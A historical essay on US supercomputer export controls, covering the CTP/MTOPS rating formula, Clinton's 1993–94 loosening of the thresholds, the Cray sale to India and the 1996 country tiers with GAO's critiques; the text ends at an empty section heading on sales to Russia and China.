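# The Clinton administration's 1993 loosening of supercomputer export controls

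## How computers were controlled before 1993, and how their power was measured

From the early Cold War onwards, the United States and its allies restricted the sale of computers abroad, because a machine that forecasts the weather or models an oil field can also help to design a bomb. By the early 1990s the restrictions depended on a computer's speed rating. Makers needed a government licence to export a computer rated above a certain level, and the fastest machines, which the regulations called supercomputers, were subject to extra conditions. In September 1993 the Clinton administration announced that it would raise these levels steeply, and in February 1994 the legal threshold for a supercomputer rose from 195 to 1,500 millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Interest in these rules has revived now that Washington restricts exports of AI chips. Galeev and Sastry, in *The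 Cold War History of Export Controls*, treat the chip restrictions as a continuation of the same strategy.

### What the controls were for

The official reasons for the controls varied. In June 1991 President George H. W. Bush's press secretary gave the spread of nuclear weapons and missiles as the main worry (Fitzwater 1991, *Statement by Press Secretary Fitzwater on Supercomputer Export Controls*). Nine months later Bush listed cryptology (the making and breaking of codes), strategic defence and submarine warfare (Bush 1992, *Message to the Congress Reporting on the National Emergency*). Designers of conventional weapons also used fast computers, for example to develop stealth aircraft and acoustic detectors for shallow water (Johnston 1998, *U.S. Export Control Policy in the High Performance Computer Sector*).

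It is not obvious how much a supercomputer helps a bomb programme. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) points out that people using slide rules developed the first atomic weapons. Simulating a nuclear explosion also requires data and computer codes that derive partly from real tests, and few countries have those. By this reasoning, a fast machine would most help a state that has already tested weapons and wants to make them smaller or better, or to improve them without further tests that outsiders could detect. Russia and China fit that description better than a country starting from nothing.

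The fullest statement of the policy's logic came later, in a Stanford study for the Commerce and Defense departments. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995) argued that the controls rested on three premises: that some important security problems could be solved well only with high-performance computers, that some hostile or worrying countries had the scientists and military programmes to use the answers, and that the computers had features that made them possible to control. The policy would be pointless if either of the first two premises failed, and unworkable if the third did. The study also pointed out that the first premise assumes that raw calculating performance matters most for these problems and that one number can measure it.

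### CoCom and the licences

The allies coordinated their restrictions through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, which they set up in 1949 to keep militarily useful technology from the communist bloc. CoCom was not based on a treaty, but its members, eventually 17, kept a common list of controlled goods and could block one another's sales. According to Galeev and Sastry, only the United States also required permission for re-export, and members often overlooked evasion.

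Accounts differ on how well this worked for computers. Galeev and Sastry list mainframes and supercomputers that were smuggled east, while Goodman and colleagues found few cases in which a country of concern covertly obtained and used a Western high-performance machine. Part of the disagreement may be over what counts as a supercomputer. Galeev and Sastry call a 1983 diversion of VAX machines a supercomputer case, but the National Academies' *Report of the Subpanel on Computer Technology* (1991) classifies the VAX as a minicomputer, a much more ordinary type of machine.

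Real supercomputers were easy to guard, according to the National Academies panel, because they were large and heavy, were built by the tens or hundreds, kept internal records of who used them, and needed the vendor's engineers for years after the sale. By contrast, the panel thought commodity products were impossible to control and should be exempted from controls. It proposed counting a product as a commodity if it met six of eight conditions, among them a million units built, a price under $25,000 and a volume under one cubic metre.

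Washington allowed some computer sales to the East. Goodman and colleagues recount that Control Data Corporation sold several Cyber machines to the Soviet oil and gas industries with government approval during the Ford administration, and that the Carter and Reagan administrations later cancelled other large sales as relations soured.

In the United States, the Commerce Department issued export licences, including individual and general licences. An individual licence (a "validated license" in the regulations) covered one export, and the exporter had to apply and wait for it. A general licence was a standing permission, so the exporter could ship without applying if the goods and destination met its conditions. Computer companies therefore cared about how fast a machine could be and still qualify for a general licence.

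By 1993, any computer rated above 12.5 MTOPS generally needed an individual export licence. That was about the power of an Intel 486 processor running at 33 megahertz, which *Clinton Dramatically Raises Export Standard for Supers* (HPC Select News, 1993) described as something a serious amateur might buy for home use for roughly $1,000. At 195 MTOPS, about sixteen times higher, a machine was classed as a supercomputer, and its buyer could face security safeguards including round-the-clock surveillance, software that recorded what the machine was doing, and limits on who could enter the room.

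### From a list of machines to 195 MTOPS

CoCom formerly measured computers by their processing data rate, roughly the number of bits a machine could process each second. An early presidential decision, *U.S. Policy on the Export of Computers to Communist Countries*, raised the limit for easy approval from 8 million bits per second to 32 million. In January 1985 the Commerce Department lifted controls on personal computers for the first time, exempting those below 2 million, such as the Apple II and the Radio Shack TRS-80, as Lachica reported in *Controls on Exports Of Some Computers Are Lifted by U.S.* (1985). The agencies disagreed about the upper limit. Defense Department officials spoke of a "red line" at 48 million, above which no mainframe could go to the Soviet bloc. Commerce officials interviewed for *Commerce Dept. Will Strengthen Monitoring of Computer Exports* said CoCom had rejected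 any such line, but conceded that something like it existed in practice.

The fastest machines had a separate control regime. Until the early 1980s American firms faced no competition at the top of the market. Once Japanese makers caught up, restrictions imposed by the United States alone would only have sent customers to them, so in 1984 the two governments agreed to control supercomputer exports jointly. For seven years they worked from a list of about ten named machines, adding new models that exceeded 100 megaflops, or 100 million floating-point operations (the arithmetic used in scientific calculation) per second. The Commerce Department published no regulations for these controls and settled terms with the manufacturers case by case. The manufacturers came to regard the decisions as arbitrary. According to Johnston, they also complained that Japan enforced the guidelines more loosely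 and let its own firms sell where American firms could not.

A 1988 trade act required the Commerce Department to define a supercomputer. According to Goodman and colleagues, the department proposed a threshold of 160 megaflops in December 1988, which was the theoretical peak of the Cray-1, a 1970s machine. In January 1990 it proposed three thresholds instead: 100, 150 and 300 megaflops, each tied to a different level of safeguards depending on the country of destination. Neither proposal became final, because the agreement with Japan was due for renegotiation. East–West relations were improving, and several European firms not bound by the agreement seemed ready to enter the supercomputer business.

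The National Academies panel warned that desktop machines would pass 100 megaflops during 1991. They would then count as supercomputers under the government's own definition, and the number of sites to police would rise from a few hundred to tens of thousands. The panel favoured keeping the controls but with a threshold that rose as the industry advanced, for instance one that always covered the most powerful few per cent of machines.

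In June 1991 the United States and Japan agreed on a fixed threshold, defining a supercomputer as any machine rated at 195 MTOPS or more, and gave each other 30 days to review licence applications. Sales to close allies became easier, while countries outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty faced strict safeguards. Exporters were pleased at first because the new threshold freed some systems, such as the Cray XMS, from supercomputer controls. By 1993, however, workstations (powerful desktop computers for engineers) had reached 195 MTOPS, and companies that had never considered themselves supercomputer makers had to follow the supercomputer rules.

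### How the rating worked

When CoCom changed the control threshold in June 1990, it also replaced the processing data rate with composite theoretical performance (CTP), expressed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). The old measure had become a poor guide to a computer's power. Lawrence (1989), in *Issues in Interpreting the Export Administration Regulations' "Processing Data Rate"*, compared two machines built from identical processors. One had sixteen processors, each with its own memory, and the other had two processors sharing a single memory. The rules then in force for China rated processors separately unless they shared memory, so the sixteen-processor machine could fall within the limit while the much weaker one exceeded it.

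CTP was meant to improve on the earlier measure. The version described below comes from the Bureau of Export Administration's *Computers* (1994), the rule that also raised the supercomputer threshold. The rating was theoretical in that nobody had to run a program on the machine. Exporters calculated it from the shortest instruction times the manufacturer certified, and if a brochure claimed that two parts of the computer operated at once, that was enough for the rule to treat them as doing so. *Benchmarks to Supplant Export "FPDR" Calculations* (Bailey, Brooks and colleagues, 1988) had examined rating computers by benchmarks, which are timed runs of standard programs. Commerce's export office sponsored that report, which was written by scientists from NASA and the national laboratories, but CoCom continued to use a calculation.

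The calculation has three steps. The first is to find a rate, R, for each computing element (a circuit that does arithmetic). For floating-point work, R is 1 divided by the time in microseconds that the element takes to do an addition or a multiplication, whichever is faster. For whole-number arithmetic, which counts for a third as much, R is 1 divided by three times the addition time. An element that completes one floating-point operation on every tick of a 100-megahertz clock takes 0.01 microseconds per operation, so its R is 100. An element that does an addition and a multiplication in the same tick counts as two elements.

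The second step adjusts for word length, WL, the number of bits in the numbers that the element handles. Longer words allow more precise calculation, and the rule gives credit for them through a factor L:

L = 1/3 + WL/96

L is 1 for 64-bit numbers (1/3 + 2/3) and 2/3 for 32-bit numbers. The element's theoretical performance, TP, is R times L, so the element above has a TP of 100 MTOPS if it works at that pace on 64-bit numbers and about 67 if it handles only 32-bit numbers. If an element handles several lengths, the exporter uses the highest result.

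The third step combines the elements, starting with the fastest:

CTP = TP1 + C2·TP2 + C3·TP3 + ... + Cn·TPn

The first element counts in full. The rating of each later one is multiplied by a factor, C, which depends on how tightly the hardware connects it to the rest. For processors that do not share memory, C is 0.75 from the 2nd to the 32nd, 0.60 from the 33rd to the 64th, 0.45 from the 65th to the 256th, and 0.30 after that. Slow connections reduce C further. The exporter adds up the maximum data rates of the channels attached to a processor, divides the sum by 20 megabytes per second, and multiplies C by the result or by 1, whichever is smaller. But if the processors are rated above 50 MTOPS, the 2nd to the 12th keep a C of 0.75 however slow their channels are.

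A computer with 20 processors of 100 MTOPS each, no shared memory, and channels of at least 20 megabytes per second would be rated at 1,525 MTOPS, because the first processor counts for 100 and each of the other nineteen for 75. That is just over the 1994 supercomputer threshold. With nineteen processors, the computer would be rated at 1,450 and stay under it. Three processors would have been enough to exceed the old threshold of 195.

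| Twenty processors, no shared memory | Calculation | CTP in MTOPS |
|---|---|---|
| 64-bit, channels of 20 MByte/s or more | 100 + 19 × 75 | 1,525 |
| 64-bit, channels of 5 MByte/s | 100 + 11 × 75 + 8 × 18.75 | 1,075 |
| 32-bit, channels of 20 MByte/s or more | 66.7 + 19 × 50 | about 1,017 |
| 64-bit, in twenty workstations on a local network | no addition | 100 each |

The last row follows from a note in the rule. Exporters were to add up the performance of processors only when specially designed hardware made them work together, not when they were joined by a local or wide area network or by any connection that software provides. Twenty 100-MTOPS workstations in an office therefore counted as twenty separate computers, even though a buyer could link them to work on one problem, a practice known as clustering. It is hard to see what else the regulators could have done, because almost any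 office computer can join a network, and a rule that counted networks would have had to rate all the computers in a building as one.

### What the rating left out

Lawrence had asked that an export measure rank computers by what they can do and give consistent, predictable results. CTP's pages of definitions mostly served consistency and predictability. CTP had an obvious limit as a ranking, since a computer's actual speed depends on the program. A calculation that cannot be divided runs on one processor at a time, so the 1,525-MTOPS machine runs it no faster than a 100-MTOPS workstation with the same chip. A calculation that splits into nearly independent pieces may run about as well on the twenty networked workstations as on the supercomputer.

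A computer's performance depends a great deal on how fast data moves, which the CTP formula measures only crudely. Channel speed above 20 megabytes per second adds nothing to the score, and the formula ignores memory size and software. In *High-Performance Computing*, Goodman, Levin and colleagues (1994), a group of American and Russian specialists, gave the example of Intel's iPSC/860, a parallel computer built largely from commercial parts that a determined buyer could find. Intel had put hundreds of man-years into the programs that managed the machine's resources, and the specialists judged the hardware "all but useless" without them. A Russian laboratory that assembled the same chips without those programs would have had a machine with the same CTP but much less usable computing power.

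Export controls based on CTP also did little to restrict many military systems. Goodman and colleagues noted that these systems, including command and communications networks, depend more on the links between computers than on the speed of any one machine. They warned the government not to "delude itself" that the policy was holding such systems back.

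## The 1993 announcement and the 1994 rule

During the 1992 campaign, Bill Clinton promised Silicon Valley that he would ease export licensing. Johnston recounts that he criticised Bush for neglecting economic security and that California's technology companies gave him significant support. A month after taking office, Clinton and Vice President Al Gore visited Silicon Graphics, a workstation maker in Mountain View, California. *Clinton/Gore on export controls*, a White House transcript circulated by Banisar (1993), records Clinton promising a review and repeating a complaint he had heard at dinner the night before. The complaint was that a company selling much the same product to the same customer needed a new permit each time, which the government always granted, but only after six months. Gore was more guarded, telling employees that some businesses were so anxious for new customers that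 they paid too little attention to what those customers might do with the goods.

The agencies at first loosened the controls in small steps. In August 1993 they raised the threshold for requiring an individual licence from 12.5 to 67 MTOPS, and after the industry protested they discussed raising it to 110. According to Wemple's retrospective in the *Washington Monthly*, an article warmly favourable to Clinton, manufacturers were by then preparing to mass-produce machines with Intel's Pentium chip and Digital Equipment's Alpha chip that would reach about 200 MTOPS. Either threshold would have been out of date within months.

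### Six weeks of lobbying

The Computer Systems Policy Project, an alliance of 13 large American computer companies, spent August and September lobbying for a bigger change. Its members included IBM, Apple, Hewlett-Packard, Sun, Cray Research and Silicon Graphics. HPC Select News reported that the group feared the administration would recommend long-term reforms but do nothing about the new machines, and so set out to create a sense of crisis. It repeatedly brought chief executives to Washington. Its lobbyist, Kenneth Kay, warned officials that companies would ship tens of thousands of advanced computers later that year and that licence applications would flood the Commerce Department unless the rules changed before the fourth quarter. The Chamber of Commerce and the National Association of Manufacturers lobbied too. Clinton eventually announced the levels the industry had asked for.

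Edward McCracken, the head of Silicon Graphics, had more direct access. According to the trade-press account, which drew on the Associated Press, McCracken raised the industry's needs over lunch with Clinton in September, and the president then wrote a quick note telling aides to be bolder. That account is hard to reconcile with Clinton's letter to McCracken of 15 September, which Representative Curt Weldon, a Republican critic, later read into the Congressional Record's *National Security* (1999). In it, Clinton thanked McCracken for coming to lunch and then brought up export controls as a topic "we were not able to discuss at lunch". McCracken may have mentioned the subject in passing, or the account may have been exaggerated. The letter is better evidence on this point because Clinton wrote it and was at the lunch.

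Clinton wrote that unnecessary controls cost American companies $9 billion a year in lost sales "by some estimates". The National Security Council was leading work on reforms, which he hoped to announce by 30 September. The control level for computers was being raised to 67 MTOPS. He wanted it higher but gave no final figure because the agencies had not finished their review. He also promised faster licensing, wider use of licences that covered repeated shipments, and an end to many controls that only the United States imposed.

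In Congress, Weldon later called McCracken one of Clinton's biggest contributors and presented the letter as a promise of favours. Senator Thad Cochran quoted it at a hearing that the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs published as *Proliferation and U.S. Export Controls* (1997), after Silicon Graphics machines had turned up in Russian weapons laboratories. The letter was unusually attentive for a president writing to a computer company, but the lobbying more plausibly affected the size and timing of the change than its direction. The review was already under way when Clinton wrote the letter, and two weeks later he publicly announced much the same programme. In August officials had been discussing 110 MTOPS, and by the end of September Clinton had settled on 194 and was asking the allies for 500.

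He also met less resistance inside the government than his predecessors had. The Defense Department had blocked similar proposals under Reagan and Bush but had now dropped its opposition, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Clinton Unveils Sweeping New Export Strategy* (1993). William Perry, then deputy secretary of defense, had long favoured looser controls. Wemple reports that Perry and his deputies infuriated mid-level Pentagon staff who had spent their careers fighting such changes.

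### What Clinton announced

Clinton presented the new policy on 29 September 1993 as part of a National Export Strategy, which also included loans and advice for exporters. Companies could now ship any computer below the supercomputer threshold, up to 194 MTOPS, without an individual licence, except to the former Eastern bloc, China and what Washington called rogue states. Loosening the controls further required negotiating with other governments. The administration asked CoCom to accept 500 MTOPS, forty times the level at the start of the year, and proposed raising the supercomputer threshold to 2,000. It also aimed to cut licence processing times for more powerful machines by a quarter.

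In *Remarks Announcing the National Export Strategy and an Exchange With Reporters* (1993), Clinton said that the reforms would end or loosen controls on technology exports worth $35 billion, "ultimately 70 percent of all the computers". The trade press reported that $24 billion of computer exports would be freed at once and perhaps another $6 billion after consultation with the allies. The totals differ mostly because Clinton's included telecommunications equipment and goods whose controls would be loosened rather than ended. The trade-press figures covered only computers and seem to correspond to the two steps, 194 MTOPS immediately and 500 later. The remaining $5 billion may be telecommunications, although neither account gives a breakdown.

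None of these sums represents new sales. American companies sold about $30 billion of computers abroad in 1992, by Wemple's figures, and only a little over a third of that needed a licence, so the $24 billion cannot be the value of exports that the old rules had been holding up. It was more likely a forecast of the exports that would have needed licences once new, faster models replaced the old ones. Clinton's 600,000 jobs were ones that computer production already supported. He must have counted well beyond the manufacturers, because the American Electronics Association put employment in the computer industry at 266,000 that year.

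Clinton presented the change as compatible with security. He said he worried more about weapons of mass destruction than he had on taking office, and argued that dropping unnecessary controls would make the remaining ones work better. This argument is reasonable if officials spend the time they save on the dangerous cases, but it does not help anyone decide which computers are dangerous.

### What took effect in February 1994

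The Bureau of Export Administration published the rule on 24 February 1994. It took effect the same day, without prior public comment, because the Commerce Department treated it as a matter of foreign affairs. Some of the levels in the rule were higher than those in the announcement, and others were lower.

| Level in MTOPS | Early 1993 | Announced September 1993 | Rule of February 1994 |
|---|---|---|---|
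| Legal definition of a supercomputer | 195 and above | 2,000 and above | 1,500 and above |
| General licence, most friendly countries | up to 12.5 | up to 194 at once, 500 proposed | up to 1,000 |
| General licence, eligible countries on the nuclear watch list | up to 12.5 | up to 194 at once, 500 proposed | up to 500 |
| General licence, most other destinations | up to 12.5 | left out of the 194 level | up to 260 |

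The supercomputer threshold was lower than Clinton had proposed, but the general-licence level for most friendly countries was 1,000 MTOPS, twice the 500 he had mentioned. The general-licence levels probably mattered more to manufacturers of workstations and mid-sized machines. A computer of 1,200 MTOPS was no longer legally a supercomputer, so it was exempt from the special safeguards, but its maker still had to apply for a licence to sell it abroad.

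The 260 MTOPS level followed a change in CoCom's list. It applied everywhere except a few embargoed countries, Iran, Syria, and the South African military and police. The rule's passages on China are hard to reconcile. The bureau excluded China from the more generous general licence and stated that all controlled computers going there still needed an individual licence. Yet China was not among the exceptions to the 260 level, and elsewhere in the rule the bureau applied the national-security requirement to controlled destinations only above 260. On either reading, anything faster than 260 MTOPS still needed individual approval for China. Russia was not among the exceptions either, so a company could apparently send it a 250 MTOPS machine, which had counted as a supercomputer the day before, without applying for a licence.

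A less conspicuous paragraph covered computers already exported. If an exporter had accepted conditions to get an individual licence for a machine that now qualified for a general licence, those conditions lapsed, as did any the foreign buyer had agreed to. Restrictions on re-export remained. Buyers of older machines could therefore drop safeguards that American officials had spent months negotiating.

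The bureau explained the drop from 2,000 to 1,500 by saying that it had agreed on 1,500 with "our partner in the supercomputer regime", meaning Japan, and that the United States was still seeking 2,000. Johnston instead credits officials at the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, then a separate agency, who lobbied loudly for a lower figure. He relies on a mid-February 1994 report in *Defense News*.

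Both could be true. The arms control agency's opposition to 2,000 MTOPS might have made American negotiators less insistent, and officials would be unlikely to air a quarrel among themselves in a published regulation. But if the agency had won the argument outright, the Commerce Department would hardly have announced that it still wanted the higher number. At most the agency seems to have won a delay. The practical difference was also modest, since the twenty-processor machine that just exceeded 1,500 MTOPS would have needed only seven more processors to reach 2,000.

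### The industry's case

The computer companies' best argument was that licensing took too long. Luke Alexander of Sun Microsystems told Congress in May 1994 that the company's products had an average life of 18 months. If Clinton's dinner companion was right about six-month waits, waiting for a licence could take up a third of that time. Wemple adds that such delays damaged exporters' reputations as reliable suppliers, even when the government eventually approved the sale.

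Their argument about foreign competition was weaker, at least as they presented it. In June 1993 a Sun executive complained that American companies were losing sales of workstations and personal computers to Taiwanese and Korean manufacturers outside CoCom. This is plausible for personal computers, which many firms could assemble from standard parts. It is less so for large scientific machines, where the serious foreign competition came from Japan, which had agreed to the same threshold. The American Electronics Association argued that buyers could turn a mid-range workstation into a supercomputer by swapping in a board with faster processors, like "a Lego set". That is a reason not to control workstations by speed, but it also means that lifting controls on a modest machine could give buyers a more powerful one. The 1994 rule dealt with this by denying the general licence to exporters who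 knew that the buyer would use the goods to build or improve a supercomputer, though exporters who did not know could still ship.

The amount of money at stake is uncertain. The $9 billion in Clinton's letter covered export controls of all kinds. In 1994 the Council on Competitiveness, which favoured freer trade, estimated the losses from the remaining controls on high-performance computers at $640 million in sales and 12,240 jobs. American computer exports grew from $31 billion in 1993 to $49 billion in 1999, but foreign demand for computers was rising quickly anyway, and Wemple concedes that neither side has determined how much of the growth came from looser controls.

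Even so, keeping the old levels is hard to defend. In 1997, William Reinsch, who ran export controls at the Commerce Department, told senators that shops were selling personal computers above 195 MTOPS for less than $2,000. Keeping that threshold would have classified all of them as supercomputers.

### The Cray sale to India

Both sides cited the same failed sale. Cray Research had built a $10 million supercomputer for the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore, but in March 1993 the machine was still at Cray's factory in Wisconsin, where engineers used its insides to test spare parts. Auerbach (1993) reported in *Cray Deal a Casualty of Atomic Weapon Fears* that India had given up on the purchase in December 1992, after American officials spent two years arguing over how to keep the machine from being used for nuclear weapons and missile work. The United States had wanted Cray employees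 stationed at the institute, and the Indian government balked, according to a newsletter report that Halan (1993) posted as *Unable to Buy a Cray, India Builds Its Own Supercomputers*.

Meanwhile India had built a supercomputer called the Param, which linked as many as 256 small processors. The latest model cost $350,000, and Auerbach described it as 28 times more powerful than the Cray that India had wanted, though far less powerful than Cray's best. Fourteen customers had bought a Param, including universities in Canada, Britain and Germany and two research institutes in Russia. India could use its own machines in its nuclear programme without anyone's permission, and could sell them to any buyer. Willard Workman of the US Chamber of Commerce called the affair "a horror story" for both trade and non-proliferation. Lisa Kjaer of Cray said the US government had in effect created a competitor.

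Gary Milhollin, who directed the Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control, thought instead that India's need to build its own machine vindicated the policy. He argued that someone's ability to make a pistol is no reason to sell him an assault rifle. An unnamed American official told Johnston that the delay had held back India's covert nuclear weapons work. The official also argued that American companies had not lost the sale to a foreign rival, since India would not have had to develop a supercomputer itself if a rival had been offering an equivalent one.

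The evidence does not fully support either side. The industry's version conflicts with the dates, because India introduced the Param in October 1991, more than a year before the Cray deal collapsed. If the project took anything like the three years that Auerbach mentions, it began before Cray applied for this licence in 1990. Earlier disputes with Washington may well have prompted the project, but this one did not. The Param was also not yet much of a commercial threat. Fourteen machines at $350,000 each come to $4.9 million, about half the price of the one Cray that India did not buy. The claim that the Param was 28 times faster probably compares peak speeds, which overstate the practical performance of a machine with hundreds of small processors.

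The critics' claim about delay is no better supported. India had exploded a nuclear device in 1974, and none of the accounts identifies a weapons problem that Indian scientists could not solve without a Cray. The claim about foreign competition was sound when India first had to look for an alternative, but it became weaker once the Param was on sale.

India's weather service already had a Cray from an earlier sale, which it used to track monsoons. In May 1992 the *Times of India* reported that the computer's operators had turned away engineers who wanted to make urgent calculations for a combat aircraft and surface-to-surface missiles. Cray cited this as proof that safeguards worked. It is reasonable evidence that they did, but also good evidence that Indian weapons engineers wanted the computer. Safeguards can manage the risk from a worrying buyer, which suggests that Washington's mistake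 in the Bangalore case was spending two years on the terms.

### Bryen's warning

Stephen Bryen, a former Defense Department official in charge of export controls, testified to a House committee on 14 September 1993, the day before Clinton wrote to McCracken. Bryen called looser controls a "prescription for proliferation". He was thinking of Iraq, which had bought much of what it needed for its weapons programmes from Western companies with their governments' approval. Bryen thought those governments would have been more careful if every licence had also needed to pass an international review, and that without such a system they would repeat the mistake. After the announcement, Kenneth Timmerman, who had written about the sales to Iraq, called it an open invitation to proliferators, and the *Washington Post* columnist Lally Weymouth thought it good news for Syria, Iran and North Korea.

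Taken literally, Weymouth's claim was wrong. The September changes excluded rogue states, and the 1994 rule still required an individual licence to export computers as slow as 6 MTOPS to Iran or Syria. A buyer in either country would have had to obtain a machine through a third country, though that did become easier to do unnoticed once companies could ship to the third country without applying for a licence.

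The critics had a stronger case about the countries on the government's own nuclear watch list. The 1994 rule raised the threshold for nuclear controls on these countries from 195 MTOPS to 500. An exporter could now send a 400 MTOPS machine to an eligible country on the list without prior government review. Exporters still needed a licence if they knew that the buyer was working on nuclear weapons or missiles, but this safeguard depended heavily on how much a company knew about its customers and how hard it tried to find out.

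Iraq was an awkward example for both sides. In April 1994 the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, criticised a 1988 decision to let Iraq buy computers that may later have helped with nuclear weapons design. Officials had reviewed and approved that sale, so a lower threshold would have made no difference. The case supports Bryen's argument that other governments should also review sales better than it supports keeping the old MTOPS levels. But CoCom closed in 1994, and its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, gave members no power to veto one another's sales.

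## The 1996 country tiers, sales to Russia and China, and the response of Congress

The 1994 limits lasted less than two years. On 6 October 1995 Clinton announced a new system that set limits according to the buyer's country, effective January 1996. *Export Controls on Computers*, the White House fact sheet for the announcement, gave two reasons for the new levels. Officials expected computers of up to 7,000 MTOPS to become widely available within two years, and they judged that a significant number of important security uses needed 10,000 MTOPS or more.

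### Four tiers of countries

Officials assigned each country to a tier based on its weapons programmes, the non-proliferation agreements it had joined, its own export controls, its relations with the United States, any UN sanctions against it and its licensing history. The table shows the fastest computer a company could ship to each tier without an individual licence.

| Tier | Countries | Limit in MTOPS |
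|---|---|---|
| 1 | Western Europe, Japan, Canada, Mexico, Australia, New Zealand | none |
| 2 | Latin America, South Korea, South-East Asia, South Africa, Poland, Hungary and others | 10,000 |
| 3 | Russia, China, India, Pakistan, Israel, most of the Middle East and others | 7,000 for civilian buyers, 2,000 for military or weapons-related ones |
| 4 | Iraq, Iran, Libya, North Korea, Cuba, Sudan, Syria | near-total ban |

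In tier 3, a company could send a 6,000 MTOPS computer to a Chinese weather service without a licence, but it needed one to send a 2,500 MTOPS computer to a Chinese missile designer. Exporters now had to screen their own customers, which government officials had mostly done before 1996 when they reviewed licence applications. Companies also had to keep records of each buyer and the intended use, and report their unlicensed sales every quarter. As before, even a slow computer needed a licence if the exporter knew that it would go to a weapons project.

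Auditors at the General Accounting Office (GAO) doubted that companies could do this job. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998), a review requested by Senator Cochran, pointed out that telling a civilian buyer from a military one in China sometimes took information that only the US government had. The companies' records were also patchy. One manufacturer sold through several resellers but reported only one of them, and another gave "resale" as the end use of several computers. The change also made violations harder to prove. Previously, an unlicensed export to almost any country was itself an offence, but now the government had to show that the exporter knew, or had reason to know, that the buyer was military or weapons-related.

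Licence approvals for high-performance computers fell from 395 in fiscal 1995 to 42 in fiscal 1997, and officials no longer saw most sales beforehand. The old system had rarely stopped a sale outright: the Commerce Department denied only one application in fiscal 1995, compared with six in fiscal 1997. But it had let officials attach conditions to sales, and some of the companies that withdrew their applications may have expected a refusal.

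Exports rose from 301 machines in fiscal 1995 to 3,330 in fiscal 1997, even though the threshold for counting a machine rose from 1,500 MTOPS to 2,000. GAO cautioned that the new rules might not explain all of the change. Ordinary machines were also getting faster and crossing the 2,000 MTOPS line. Tier 3 countries bought 25 machines in fiscal 1995 and 171 in fiscal 1997, but their share of the total fell from about 8 per cent to 5.

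### The Stanford study

The new limits relied heavily on the 1995 study by Goodman and colleagues at Stanford, who considered a computer uncontrollable when tracking and restricting it took more effort than government and industry would fund. They identified six factors that affected controllability: the computer's power, how easily its owner could upgrade it, its size, the number of units made and sold, whether the maker sold directly or through resellers, and the price of the cheapest version.

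Goodman and colleagues also reasoned that a model would be beyond control after about two years on open sale, because its first owners would start replacing it and the manufacturer would no longer know where the old machines went. They therefore concluded that computers of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were already uncontrollable in 1995 and that those of 7,000 would be by 1997. They also found that many American military and intelligence applications ran at about 7,000 MTOPS or at 10,000 and above. Officials could therefore set limits of 7,000 and 10,000 and argue that they were giving up only controls they could not enforce.

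GAO disputed both parts of this reasoning. Its auditors found no data to support the claim that these computers were uncontrollable. Goodman and colleagues had not estimated what control would cost, and they put the number of units at which tracking becomes difficult between 200 and several thousand. Cochran also argued, at a September 1998 hearing published as the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs' *GAO Report on High Performance Computers* (1999), that if controllability depends on willingness to pay, a government can make any computer uncontrollable by declining to spend money on controlling it. Harold Johnson, who presented GAO's findings, agreed that the definition could be read that way but declined to say that the study lacked credibility.

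The second, more serious criticism was that the Stanford group examined only American uses of fast computers, although Commerce and Defense had asked it to assess how countries of concern could use them for military purposes. Goodman told GAO that the government did not systematically collect the necessary information. The administration raised the limits without doing its own threat assessment. A former Defense Department official said nobody had asked the department for one. Scientists at the Energy Department's weapons laboratories had already gathered information on how such countries could use these machines in nuclear work, but the Commerce Department did not obtain it before the decision.

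The Defense Department disputed this account and said it had considered the risks in 1995. The only supporting documents GAO saw were general rankings of countries and lists of American military uses for supercomputers. The National Security Council, which coordinates security policy for the president, refused to show the auditors its material, so they could not rule out a better analysis. But if the administration had one, it would have had good reason to produce it in 1998.

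Officials also could not explain why they had set the military limit for tier 3 at 2,000 MTOPS when, according to their own study, anything below 4,000 was uncontrollable. They told GAO they had wanted to be conservative. Johnson thought the number would have been higher if the computer industry had dictated it.

### Foreign availability or controllability

In a companion report, also called *Export Controls* (1998), GAO applied the legal test of foreign availability to see whether tier 3 buyers could have bought elsewhere, and found few alternatives above 2,000 MTOPS. Subsidiaries of American companies dominated overseas sales. Of three Japanese competitors, two had sold nothing to tier 3 and the third did not break its sales down by country. One German company had made a few such sales. China's own machines ran at about 2,500 MTOPS, India's at about 2,000, and Russia had never built anything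 faster than that. No American company reported losing a tier 3 sale to a foreign rival.

This last finding is weaker evidence than it seems, because American firms could sell computers of up to 7,000 MTOPS to civilian buyers in tier 3 without a licence, so there was little reason for them to lose sales. Reinsch predicted that if Washington shut them out, Korean, Taiwanese and European firms would be competing at the top of the market within nine to twelve months. He offered no evidence for that timetable, and the foreign firms would have had to catch up with American technology first.

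Reinsch's main reply to GAO was that the legal test was the wrong one, because it measures whether foreign makers can supply enough comparable machines to replace American ones, while a weapons programme might need only "four or five, or maybe ten". He said thousands of American computers were already in countries that could buy them freely, and his staff had found websites in the Netherlands, Canada, Austria and Israel offering used machines, many of them above 2,000 MTOPS. GAO confirmed that German and British officials did not enforce American restrictions on re-exporting computers that had needed no licence, which supported part of his argument.

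The two sides were mostly answering different questions. GAO was right that no foreign industry was ready to replace the American one, but a determined government could probably get a few machines second-hand, as Reinsch argued. Neither could give a count of diverted machines, and GAO could not establish whether tier 1 buyers had improperly re-exported any.

Reinsch also argued that the market had since borne out the Stanford study's predictions. The export figures do not settle whether he was right. American companies exported 425 computers rated between 5,000 and 10,000 MTOPS from January 1996 to September 1997. By the study's measure, that is either twice the number at which control becomes difficult or a small fraction of it.

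In his prepared statement, *Testimony of William A. Reinsch* (1998), Reinsch also argued that computers were "not a choke point for military production". American engineers had designed the weapons then in service on machines of less than 1,000 MTOPS. But American nuclear designers could check their calculations against data from a long series of nuclear tests. Reinsch listed good test data among the things that mattered more than a fast computer, and a country with less test data has more to gain from better simulation.

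Both sides agreed that upgrades were a problem. The limits applied to a computer as the company shipped it, and Reinsch said a buyer could order one below 2,000 MTOPS and add processor boards until it reached 5,000 or 6,000. The Stanford researchers' 1998 follow-up, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, proposed rating each model at the highest speed its owner could reach by upgrading it. GAO liked the idea and observed that it would make some supposedly uncontrollable computers controllable again. The agencies gave GAO no evidence that any country of concern had upgraded an American machine past its limit.

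### The sales to Russia and China

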